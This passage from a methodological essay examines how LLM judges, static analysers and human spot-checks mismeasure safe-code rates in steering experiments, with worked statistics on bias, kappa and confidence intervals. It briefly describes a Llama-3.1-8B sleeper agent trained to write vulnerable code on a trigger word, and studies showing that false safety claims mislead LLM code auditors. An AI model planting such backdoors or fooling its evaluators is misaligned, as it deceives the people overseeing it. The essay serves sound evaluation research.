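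If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 in both arms, the observed gain would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 times the true gain. An observed gain of 0.50 would then imply a true gain of 0.50/0.8 = 0.625, and the true safe rates would be about 0.29 and 0.92 instead of the observed 0.33 and 0.83. The 0.9 is only an illustration, since estimating a judge's error rates takes human labels.

Attenuation also makes it harder to interpret a failure. In one course project, a researcher trained Llama-3.1-8B as a "sleeper agent" that wrote vulnerable code when a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then tried to steer it back to safe code. The original sleeper-agent study had used CodeQL, but the researcher used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge instead to meet a deadline, and called this choice "definitely suboptimal". Steering did not significantly reduce the vulnerable code on 200 prompts with the trigger.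 Steering may not work on such models, or the judge may have hidden a real gain. A judge with an attenuation factor of 0.2 would shrink a gain of 20 percentage points to 4.

### Error that differs between arms

Suppose that steering does nothing, and half of the completions are safe in both arms. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 throughout. Its specificity is 0.95 at baseline but only 0.70 on steered code. The observed rates are then

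$$q_0 = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

$$q_1 = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.625$$

The judge reports a gain of 12.5 percentage points, all of it from vulnerable code that it wrongly passes.

To see what causes this, define an arm's signed error as the share of completions that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails:

$$e = (1-p)(1-Sp) - p(1-Se)$$

The observed gain is the true gain plus $e_1 - e_0$. In the example, $e_0$ is 0 and $e_1$ is 0.125. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that the bias depends on this difference, not on the judge's overall accuracy. The judge in the example is right 89% of the time across the two arms. A judge that was right only 80% of the time on each kind of code in each arm would have correctly shown no gain.

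*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true effect on adverse events was 1.0. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. A more accurate annotator who missed adverse events specifically in the treated group produced a worse estimate, 0.37.

Steering could cause differential error if it adds features that make code look safe. Consider this invented completion:

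```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND role = '" + role + "'"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

The placeholder protects only the name, so an attacker who controls the role can still inject SQL. An unsteered model might have pasted both values into the query, which is easier to spot. Both versions are vulnerable, but a judge that relies on seeing a question mark and a separately passed value will pass the steered one.

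The way Dubovikov chose his extraction prompts could make this worse. If his judge tended to pass half-protected queries, some could have ended up among the safe examples, and the vector would then point partly towards code that the judge wrongly passes.

A judge might also make the opposite error and fail a correct C# query because the bare `?` is unusual in that language. That would lower the judge's sensitivity in the steered arm and hide part of a real gain.

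Differential error is unlikely to explain the whole Phi-1.5 result. If only six of the 18 completions in each arm were safe and the judge made no other mistakes, it must have passed nine of the twelve vulnerable steered completions. Dubovikov would probably have noticed this in his manual check. The baseline figure is less certain because he may not have checked it. If nine baseline completions were safe and the judge failed three of them, the true gain would be six prompts, or 0.33.

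A judge's error rates can differ between arms even if it treats steered and unsteered code the same way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) separates two causes of such differences. The judge may react to something particular to one system's outputs, or the systems may succeed on different tasks, some of which are harder to judge.

Suppose 12 of 18 baseline completions are vulnerable. Nine contain obvious injections, which the judge always catches, and three contain subtle ones, of which it catches one. Its specificity is 10/12, or 0.83. If steering fixes the nine obvious cases and changes nothing else, specificity falls to 1/3, because only the subtle cases remain. If the judge also passes all safe code, the observed safe rate rises from 8/18 to 17/18. This gain of nine prompts equals the true gain, because the judge makes the same two mistakes in both arms and they cancel. A difference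 in specificity between arms is therefore a warning sign, but the size of the bias depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same prompts.

Patir and colleagues found that a real security judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrongly accepted about 10% of insecure results from GPT models but about 20% of those from other models. This is the reverse of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family, so researchers cannot assume which way a judge will err. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges overrate the correctness of code written by language models more often than that of code written by people. A model writes the code in both arms of a steering experiment, so this bias alone would not favour either arm.

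### Why error bars miss the bias

Any random mistakes in the judge's labels add to the variation among the 18 labels in each arm, and Dubovikov's bootstrap intervals reflect them. But resampling cannot correct a label. If the judge passed the half-protected query above, that completion counts as safe in every resample that includes it.

The interval therefore describes uncertainty about $q$, the rate this judge would report on similar prompts, not about $p$. A larger sample makes the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. In the example where steering does nothing, treating the arms as independent, the 95% interval for the gain would be roughly −0.20 to 0.45 with 18 prompts per arm. With 1,000 per arm, it would be about 0.08 to 0.17, which excludes the correct answer of zero.

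Simulating the judge's mistakes has a similar limit. Patir and colleagues randomly flipped their judge's verdicts at its measured error rates and re-ranked the models, 2,000 times for each set of rates. The same model came first in at least 98.7% of the simulations, which is good evidence that noise and constant error would not change the winner. But each simulation applied the same error rates to every model, so it could not test the effect of the gap they had found between GPT models and the rest.

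### Measured error rates on vulnerable code

Three studies report enough data to calculate both rates for judges or analysers. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 800 snippets from a public dataset, half of them vulnerable, and 142 hand-labelled Python samples written by models. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analyser, with human labels on 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to audit 374 C and C++ functions from real projects, half of them vulnerable and the other half their patched versions.

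The rates below use "safe" as the positive class. The sensitivities for Firouzi and Ghafari's analysers and for DeepSeek-chat are approximate because they are calculated from other published percentages.

| Labeller | Code | Sensitivity | Specificity | $Se+Sp-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Xu and colleagues, 800 snippets | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet | Same | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
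| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Same | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CodeQL | Same | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Xu and colleagues, 142 generated samples | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| CodeQL | Same | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| CodeQL | Firouzi and Ghafari, 1,080 generated samples | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Semgrep | Same | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Liu and Gao, 374 functions | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
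| DeepSeek-flash with reasoning | Same | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Most of these factors are far below the 0.8 in the Phi-1.5 example. The three large general-purpose judges caught about nine in ten vulnerable snippets but also flagged most of the safe ones as vulnerable. Some of these apparent errors may come from the rubric, since a snippet that fixes one flaw can still contain another. Liu and Gao's functions are also much harder to judge than a short database query, because their safety often depends on whether a check is missing elsewhere. The table's numbers should not be applied to Dubovikov's judge, but they are a reason to measure a judge's error rates on the task at hand.

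The small fine-tuned judge did best, but it had been trained on the dataset the 800 snippets came from. Its specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.78 on the generated samples, so a judge's error rates can change considerably when the code changes. Steering also changes the code, so it could change the judge's error rates too.

Xu and colleagues' main results suggest that the judge's error rates differed between arms. When a method added warnings about likely weaknesses to the prompt, the judge passed 98.6% of the Python code that Qwen3-14B wrote. With the error rates measured on the 142 samples, it should pass at most about 88% of any set of code, even if all of it is safe. Its error rates in that arm were therefore almost certainly different. Perhaps the new code was more plainly safe, or the warnings led the model to add features that make the judge more likely to rate code as safe. Human labels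 from that arm could help distinguish these explanations.

Judges do better when they have evidence to work from. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge decided whether a reported flaw matched a known vulnerability, and it agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports. Patir and colleagues' judge is shown what happened when the program ran under attack. On 307 human-labelled cases covering security and ordinary function, it wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected 20. Only five cases involved SQL injection, and the published rates imply that the judge passed all five, including two that were vulnerable. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to assume that SQL injection is easy for judges.

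### Static analysers as labellers

A static analyser avoids some of these problems. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL turns a program into a database that includes how data flows through the code, then runs queries that each describe a particular weakness. A query for SQL injection looks for a path from outside data to a database command. It would still flag the half-protected example, despite the placeholder, because the role reaches the command by another route. The query also gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see what counts as a vulnerability.

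The fixed definition is also a weakness. CodeQL's standard queries look for data from recognised outside sources, such as a web request. A Phi-1.5 prompt that begins a function with an argument called `user_input` may contain no such source, so CodeQL could miss a database query that any human reviewer would reject.

Incomplete code is also a problem for static analysers such as CodeQL, which often need code that compiles. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses Semgrep for a large comparison because Semgrep matches patterns directly in the source code. An LLM judge can also label Phi-1.5's broken completions.

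If researchers count code as safe whenever an analyser raises no alert, the analyser's failures will raise the safe rate. Such failures are common. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026), CodeQL and Semgrep reported nothing for more than half of the samples in two security datasets. The error can also differ between arms, because the analyser will miss more vulnerabilities in the steered arm if steering breaks more code.

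An analyser's total can be nearly correct even if many of its labels are wrong. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers judged 61% of the GPT-4o samples secure, and Semgrep's figure was 60%. But Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable samples, and its false alarms on safe code happened to offset these misses. With the error rates in the table, Semgrep's observed secure rate is roughly $0.46 + 0.22p$, where $p$ is the true secure rate. This is close to $p$ only when $p$ is near 0.6. If a better model raised the true rate from 0.61 to 0.90, Semgrep's figure would rise only to about 0.66.

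CodeQL classified 80% of the same samples as secure. Its specificity there was only 0.34, which cannot hold for every weakness. At that specificity, CodeQL should pass at least 66% of any set of code, but in Yan and Yao's study it passed only 35% of Llama's unsteered code when testing for unsafe deserialisation. It probably catches that flaw much more reliably because a few dangerous function calls account for most cases.

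Analysers also disagree with each other. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on the same generated code and found that CodeGuru detected 11 of 25 critical types of weakness and CodeQL only 4. The choice of analyser therefore affects which weaknesses a study counts. On Xu and colleagues' 800 snippets, CodeQL did little better than guessing, while all three general-purpose judges did somewhat better, so it isn't safe to assume, as the sleeper-agent researcher did, that CodeQL would make fewer mistakes than a judge.

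### Judges that read an analyser's notes

One way to combine the two is to give the judge the analyser's findings. Liu and Gao tested what happens when those findings are wrong. They built an analyser for C and C++ that notes each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it, and anything the function does not guarantee. They had models audit functions under six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only those relevant to the vulnerability, only irrelevant ones, a false assurance, and a false alarm. The full study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

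A false assurance was a note saying that a vulnerable function contained a check it lacked. For example, one note said that line 12 checked a value, when line 12 only returned an error code. A false alarm was a note saying that a patched function lacked a check it contained. The models could have refuted either kind of note by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of having notes at all.

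True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which may be chance. False assurances had a larger effect, reducing the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-chat caught from 75% with true notes to 64%. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect. They raised the share of patched functions that the model correctly passed from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to find the check in the code.

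To confirm the pattern, Liu and Gao wrote down their hypothesis before testing seven more models. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \left[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\right] - \left[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\right]$$

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. If models followed both kinds of note equally, $A$ would be zero. It averaged 0.16 across the seven models (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

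The models could mostly spot the false assurances but did not check them. During audits, DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Refuting an assurance may still be somewhat harder, because it requires showing that the code lacks a check.

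Rewording the notes as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but the gain did not replicate on new functions. It worked better to add a separate step in which the model first compared each claim with the code. The audit prompt then listed the refuted claims as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be due to chance.

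These experiments used notes from a tool, which Dubovikov's judge did not receive. But generated code can itself contain claims that it is safe. One of his prompts describes its function as a safe database query, and a steered model might write a comment claiming to have sanitised the input. Evidence on whether comments mislead judges is mixed. Liu and Gao cite one study in which false safety claims in comments led language models to miss vulnerabilities, and another in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on the strongest models. A researcher could test this easily by removing the comments from both arms and rerunning the judge.

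When a pipeline combines an analyser with a judge, the judge can repeat the analyser's errors. *RealSec-bench* (2026) uses a panel of language models to review an analyser's alerts, and instructs the final judge to treat the reported data flow as ground truth, even though the analyser may have traced it wrongly. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final label to human experts and uses GPT-5 only to help them interpret the code and the analysers' output. People also tend to accept the output of automated tools, so the experts' labels are more independent if they read the code before they see the tools' findings.

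## What a human spot-check can establish

Dubovikov read some of Phi-1.5's code himself at two points. While building the extraction set, he confirmed that the judge generally recognised SQL injection. After the evaluation, he read the completions from the layer 23 arm, whose safe rate was 0.83. He gives no counts for either check and doesn't mention reading the baseline completions.

### What the two checks cover

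The layer 23 check supports the 0.83 figure. If Dubovikov read all 18 completions and agreed with every label, then 15 of them are free of SQL injection by his own reading, and the figure no longer depends on the judge's general reliability. He could still have misread some. He knew they came from the steered model, and he may have seen the judge's labels first.

The baseline rate of 0.33 rests on the judge alone. The gain is the difference between the two rates, so a mistake in the baseline arm changes it as much as a mistake in the steered arm:

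| Judge's mistakes in the baseline arm | True baseline rate | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/18 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Failed three safe completions | 9/18 = 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Failed six safe completions | 12/18 = 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Passed two vulnerable completions | 4/18 = 0.22 | 0.61 |

The gain would disappear only if nine of the twelve completions that the judge failed were actually safe. Dubovikov would probably have noticed a judge that inaccurate in his general check. Together, the two checks are good evidence that the safe rate rose on these prompts, but the gain could be closer to 30 or 60 points.

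The general check is weaker evidence for the evaluation because it covered different code. The extraction prompts that Dubovikov prints are short, tidy Python. The evaluation prompts cover several languages, and some of the completions contained syntax mistakes or broke off early. A judge can do well on tidy code and worse on other code. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, for example, did worse on generated samples than on dataset snippets.

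Dubovikov also discarded the extraction prompts whose code did not come out as intended, calling these cases false positives and false negatives. Dropping them should make the steering vector cleaner, but it is not a third check, because it does not measure the judge's error rate. The judge's labels match the intended ones for the remaining 44 prompts because he removed the prompts where they didn't.

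Nothing in the post suggests that he filtered the 18 evaluation prompts in this way. Doing so would have distorted the safe rate by limiting it to prompts on which the model behaved as expected.

### Designing a check

A spot-check estimates the judge's errors on outputs that no human has read, so the sample has to represent those outputs. The simplest way to get such a sample is to draw at random from every arm, including the baseline.

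Lu and colleagues used a human spot-check to test the evaluator behind their CrypSteer results. For each of five models, they randomly picked one baseline output from each of 40 combinations of language and misuse. They then took the outputs with the same prompts and random seeds from two steered arms, for a total of 600 outputs, 200 from each arm. Because the prompts match, no arm's sample has harder tasks than another's.

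A researcher who checks only the outputs that the judge passed can find vulnerable code the judge missed, but not safe code it wrongly failed. For example, in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the researchers checked every match with a known vulnerability that the judge accepted. They found only one false acceptance, so wrongly accepted matches did not inflate their results. But when they examined the 11 vulnerabilities their tool seemed to have missed, they found that the judge had rejected correct findings for two of them. The tool had therefore found 41 of the 50 vulnerabilities, rather than the published 39.

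The labeller should not know which arm a completion came from or see the judge's verdict. Someone who knows that a completion is steered may read an ambiguous query generously, and someone who has already seen the label "safe" may look less carefully for a flaw. A short script could remove the labels from the Phi-1.5 outputs and shuffle the arms together, but an odd run of placeholders would still suggest steering.

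He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckerBench*, used a stricter procedure than most. In this benchmark, AI agents write new rules for static analysers, and Claude Opus 5 judges part of the work. Three people independently labelled 600 of the items Claude had judged. They saw the code and the relevant evidence, but not Claude's labels or reasoning. They also didn't know which agent had done the work or whether the work had passed overall.

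Human labellers also need the judge's rubric in writing, with rules for awkward cases. Otherwise, a disagreement may only mean that the human and the judge applied different definitions. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify the fix that separated the safe and vulnerable versions of a program, and one author labelled 200 of the same pairs. Most disagreements came from fixes that both replaced a dangerous function and added a check, which the author tended to label as substitutions and GPT-4.1 as added checks. A rule for mixed fixes would probably have removed many of these disagreements.

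A second person should label at least part of the sample to show how far the labels depend on who assigns them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Google often disagreed about whether a bug fix was valid, but agreed much more when they shared a rubric. Only one author reviewed the CrypSteer outputs, and Lu and colleagues say that adding an independent second annotator would be an improvement.

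The researcher must not tune the judge on the outputs used to check it. Suppose Dubovikov had found three wrong labels in the baseline arm, rewritten the judge's prompt until the judge labeled those outputs correctly, and then reported full agreement on the same 18 outputs. The agreement would show only that the new prompt fits those 18. He would need fresh outputs to find out whether the judge had improved.

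### How much a clean check proves

Suppose that a check finds no mistakes. If the judge mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ outputs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Outputs checked, with no mistakes found | Upper bound on the error rate |
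|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answer. A judge that mislabels 10% of outputs, a rate well within the bound for 18, would label all 18 correctly about 15% of the time.

The bound applies to outputs outside the check. Dubovikov has his own labels for the 18 completions he read, so he doesn't need to estimate how many the judge got wrong. The bound matters if he relies on the layer 23 check to trust the baseline labels. Even if he found no mistakes at layer 23 and the judge is equally reliable in both arms, its error rate could be as high as 15.3%. At that rate, about three of the 18 baseline labels would be wrong, enough to cut the gain from 50 points to 33. If the judge's error rates differ between the arms, the bound does not apply to the baseline.

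The bounds on each type of mistake are looser. The layer 23 arm has about 15 safe completions and three vulnerable ones. If the judge labelled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 18% for safe code and 63% for vulnerable code. Three vulnerable completions are far too few to show how often the judge misses an injection. The baseline arm probably has about 12, so checking those and finding no errors would have lowered the 63% bound to 22%.

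### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often report the share of outputs on which the judge and a human agree. This can be misleading when nearly all the outputs are safe, because a judge that passes everything will score well. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. If the judge passes a share $a$ of the outputs and the human passes a share $b$, the agreement expected by chance is

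$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Kappa is 1 when the two always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose the human labels 17 of 18 outputs safe and the judge passes all 18. They agree on 17, or 94%. But $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 17/18, so $p_e$ is also 17/18 and kappa is 0. That value is reasonable, since this judge has shown no ability to detect an injection. However, it depends on a single output, because kappa would have been 1 if the judge had flagged the vulnerable completion.

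The judge makes exactly one mistake in each row of this table:

| Human labels | Judge's mistake | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 safe, 1 vulnerable | Passes the vulnerable output | 94% | 0 |
| 17 safe, 1 vulnerable | Fails a safe output | 94% | 0.64 |
| 15 safe, 3 vulnerable | Passes a vulnerable output | 94% | 0.77 |
| 7 safe, 11 vulnerable | Fails a safe output | 94% | 0.88 |

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of outputs as well as the judge. In a steering experiment, the mix differs between arms, so a lower kappa in the steered arm does not necessarily mean the judge did worse there.

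Pooling the baseline and steered arms can make a useless judge look acceptable. A judge could pass every steered completion and fail every baseline one without reading the code. If the human labels 6 of 18 baseline completions and 15 of 18 steered ones as safe, this judge agrees with the human on 27 of 36. Its kappa is 0.5 when the arms are pooled, but 0 within each arm. The judge gets the higher pooled score by assuming that steering works, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

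Pooling had a smaller effect in *CheckerBench*. The judge assessed whether an alarm was false, whether an agent had worked properly, and whether the agent's rule captured the vulnerability. Doing this for two static analysers gave six sets of labels. Kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 and averaged 0.82, but He and colleagues report a pooled figure of 0.85 in their main text. The pooled figure is higher because most labels are positive in some sets and negative in others, so combining them lowers the agreement expected by chance.

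The most useful result to report is a two-by-two table of counts for each arm, comparing the judge's labels with the human's. Readers can calculate agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity from the four counts, but they can't recover the counts from agreement or kappa alone.

### What published checks have found

These five checks all involve code, although only Lu and colleagues' check tests labels for the security of generated programs.

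| Study | What the labels describe | Human labellers | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | Whether a finding matches a known vulnerability | Two | 50 | 48 (96%) | Not given |
| He and colleagues | Quality of new analyser rules and their alarms | Three | 600 | 556 (93%) | 0.85 |
| Yan and Yao | Whether code does its task | One | 500 | 467 (93%) | 0.87 |
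| Lu and colleagues | Whether code uses cryptography securely | One | 600 | 584 (97%) | Not given |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a bug fix is valid | Three | 115 | 90 (78%) | 0.57 |

The judge was right on 48 of 50 in the first row, but it may have rejected more than 20% of the true matches. Both of its mistakes were true matches that it rejected. The five tools in that study reported 912 findings and matched a known vulnerability 122 times, so a random sample of 50 would include only about seven accepted matches. If this sample was typical, adding the two rejected matches gives about nine true matches, of which the judge rejected two.

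He and colleagues give all the counts, which makes it possible to see both types of mistake. This is their table for the judge's hardest task, deciding whether a rule written for the Clang Static Analyzer captured the vulnerability:

| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 59 | 7 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 30 |

The judge accepted 94% of the good rules but also 19% of the bad ones. Its overall acceptance rate was 66%, close to the humans' 63%, because the good rules it rejected partly offset the bad ones it accepted. These mistakes might not offset each other for an agent that wrote more bad rules.

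The sample can't show whether the judge favoured some agents, because it included only 200 submissions from 21 combinations of model and software, fewer than ten per combination on average. One of the models was Claude Opus 4.8, which is from the same family as the judge. A steering study with the same design would show the judge's average error rate but not whether it differed between arms.

Yan and Yao's check has a similar gap. One author labelled 100 outputs for each of five weaknesses and disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 33 of the 500. They do not say how many of the disagreements came from steered outputs or which way they went. At that rate, three or four of the 51 labels in an arm would be wrong. That is about as large as the effect of steering Llama away from cross-site scripting, which reduced the number of correct outputs by four. The check also covered only correctness. The security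 labels came from CodeQL, which Yan and Yao acknowledge misses an unknown number of vulnerabilities.

For steering, the important question is whether an evaluator's errors change the comparison between arms, and Lu and colleagues come closest to answering it. Their human reviewer disagreed with the evaluator's security label on 16 of 600 outputs and with its validity label on nine. When they recalculated the comparisons with the human labels, every comparison kept its direction and none changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, which is three outputs in an arm of 200.

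Sampling error adds to this. The sample had about five security disagreements per arm, so it can estimate the bias in a comparison only to within roughly 3 points either way. That uncertainty is small compared with Llama's 15-point gain, but not compared with Qwen2.5-Coder's 5-point gain. The review also covered only 40 outputs per arm for each model.

Some researchers also check a judge by comparing it with other judges. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to score 26 chatbots for behaviour such as flattery and pretending to have feelings. The ranking barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring. But two judges can produce the same ranking even if one is much harsher, and they can also make the same mistakes. If one language model wrongly passes a half-protected query, the others may well do the same. Huang and colleagues also compared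 their judge with human labels.

### When people disagree

Human labels contain mistakes too. Shi and colleagues began with 52 fixes for five bugs. Each fix passed the test that had exposed the bug. Three raters each wrote their own rubric from the bug report and the correct fix, then judged whether the fixes were valid. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more labellers. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether to accept unnecessary changes, and sometimes what the code did.

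Much of this disagreement came from the rubrics. When the raters labelled the same fixes again with a colleague's rubric, each agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. The three then discussed their differences and wrote a shared rubric for each bug. Three new raters used these rubrics on the same 52 fixes and reached a kappa of 0.66. This figure may be somewhat high, because the original raters wrote the rubrics after seeing where they disagreed about those fixes.

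In the main study, three raters applied shared rubrics to 115 new fixes and agreed unanimously on 81. Of the 34 disagreements, 15 arose because a rater overlooked a rubric requirement, eight because the rubric was unclear, nine over unnecessary changes, and only two over whether the code worked. A careful second reader would catch many of the oversights, but resolving the unclear cases requires better rubrics.

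The judge did much worse on the fixes that divided people. These counts, some of them derived from published rates, show how often it passed a fix that the raters eventually agreed was invalid:

| Fixes | Invalid fixes | Wrongly passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 46 | 8 (17%) |
| Raters initially disagreed | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| All | 71 | 22 (31%) |

A researcher who dropped the disputed outputs from a spot-check would estimate this error rate at 17%, but it was 31% over the whole set. The disputed outputs belong in the check because the judge has to label them too. For Phi-1.5, the disputed outputs might include the debug function whose caller supplies a table name, or C# code that breaks off before it binds a value.

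Disagreement among human raters also gives a standard for the judge. In *CheckerBench*, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, and the judge agreed with their majority label at 0.85. These similar values make the judge look closer to a single rater than it probably is, because a majority of three is more reliable than any one rater and therefore easier to match. The raters split on 57 of the 600 items, with one person outvoted each time, so individual raters differed from the majority on 3.2% of their labels, while the judge differed on 7.3%. This comparison somewhat favours the raters, because their own votes count towards the majority, but the judge probably made more mistakes than a typical rater.

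### Labelling every output by hand

Lu and colleagues had 6,000 outputs per model and condition, so they had to rely on automatic labels and check a sample. High agreement on the sample still does not justify treating the automatic labels as human ones in a statistical test. Dubovikov had 72 completions, from 18 prompts in four arms, and had already read 18 of them. At two minutes each, reading the other 54 would have taken under two hours. Reading just the 18 baseline completions, which matter most for the headline gain, would have taken about half an hour.

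With only 72 outputs, it makes more sense for two people to label all of them than to label a sample. They could write the rubric first, try it on completions from other prompts, and then each label the 72 outputs independently, in random order, without seeing the arm or the judge's verdict. They could then discuss their disagreements and keep both the original and agreed labels.

The original labels would show how much the result depends on the reader. If one reader found 6 safe baseline completions and 15 safe steered ones, and the other found 8 and 14, the measured gains would be 50 and 33 percentage points. Both would support the claim that steering helped on these prompts, but the study could not present 50 points as a firm estimate.

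The judge would still be useful for exploratory work, such as comparing many steering strengths before the final evaluation. The 72 human labels would also give a two-by-two table for each arm, which could show where the judge goes wrong before anyone uses it on a larger set of prompts.

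## A confidence interval for one safe rate

Suppose two careful readers label all of Phi-1.5's completions and get the same counts as the judge, 6 of 18 safe at baseline and 15 of 18 with steering at layer 23. Even with correct labels, a different set of 18 prompts would probably have given somewhat different rates. A confidence interval allows for this by giving a range as the estimate of the true safe rate, which is the rate over all the prompts that the 18 represent.

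A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should give intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments, each with new prompts. The percentage it actually achieves is its coverage. None of the intervals below accounts for a judge's bias, and comparing two arms that share the same prompts requires a different calculation.

Dubovikov used 95% bootstrap intervals, which are a common choice. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), for example, describes an evaluation framework that reports one with every metric. For 18 yes-or-no labels, however, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and Wilson's 1927 formula does better.

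### Resampling the labels

The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap. For the layer 23 arm it works like this:

1. Write the 18 labels on slips of paper, so that 15 slips are marked "safe" and three "vulnerable".
2. Draw a slip, note the label and put the slip back. Do this 18 times to get one resample.
3. Calculate the safe rate of the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically between 1,000 and 10,000.
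5. Sort the rates and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 1,000 resamples, the interval runs from the 25th lowest rate to the 25th highest.

The 18 observed labels stand in for the population of prompts, and the variation between resamples approximates the variation between real experiments. The method is popular because it doesn't need a separate formula for each metric.

With yes-or-no labels, though, there is a formula. Every draw has a 15/18 chance of being "safe", whatever came before it. The number of safe labels in a resample, $K^*$, therefore follows a binomial distribution:

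$$P(K^* = k) = \binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{15}{18}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{3}{18}\right)^{18-k}$$

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2024) show in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* that, for any set of yes-or-no data, the percentile bootstrap gives the same interval as simulating new experiments from a model whose true rate equals the observed rate.

We can therefore calculate the ends of the interval without drawing any slips. The chance of 11 or fewer safe labels is 2.1%, and of 12 or fewer 6.5%, so the lower 2.5% point is 12 of 18, or 0.67. All 18 labels are safe in 3.8% of resamples, which is more than 2.5%, so the upper point is 18 of 18, or 1.00. The same calculation for the baseline arm gives an interval from 2 of 18 to 10 of 18, or 0.11 to 0.56.

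More resamples bring the simulated interval closer to these exact values. With 1,000 resamples, about 21 will have 11 or fewer safe labels. In about one run in five, chance raises that number to 25 or more, and the lower end of the interval comes out as 0.61 instead of 0.67. With 10,000 resamples, this almost never happens. But adding resamples doesn't show how Phi-1.5 would complete a nineteenth prompt.

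The interval from 0.67 to 1.00 is wrong at both ends. It includes a true safe rate of 1.00, which is impossible because three completions were vulnerable, and 0.98, which would produce three or more vulnerable completions in only 0.5% of experiments. It excludes 0.65, which would produce 15 or more safe completions in about 8% of experiments, too often to rule it out.

Both errors come from treating the observed rate as the true rate. If the true rate were 0.65, results would vary more between experiments than at 0.83, but the bootstrap simulates only the variation at 0.83.

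### Intervals from a formula

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, makes the same mistake. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of labels, it is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root estimates how much the rate varies between experiments, using $\hat p$ in place of the true rate. For 15 of 18 the result is 0.66 to 1.01, which goes past the highest possible rate.

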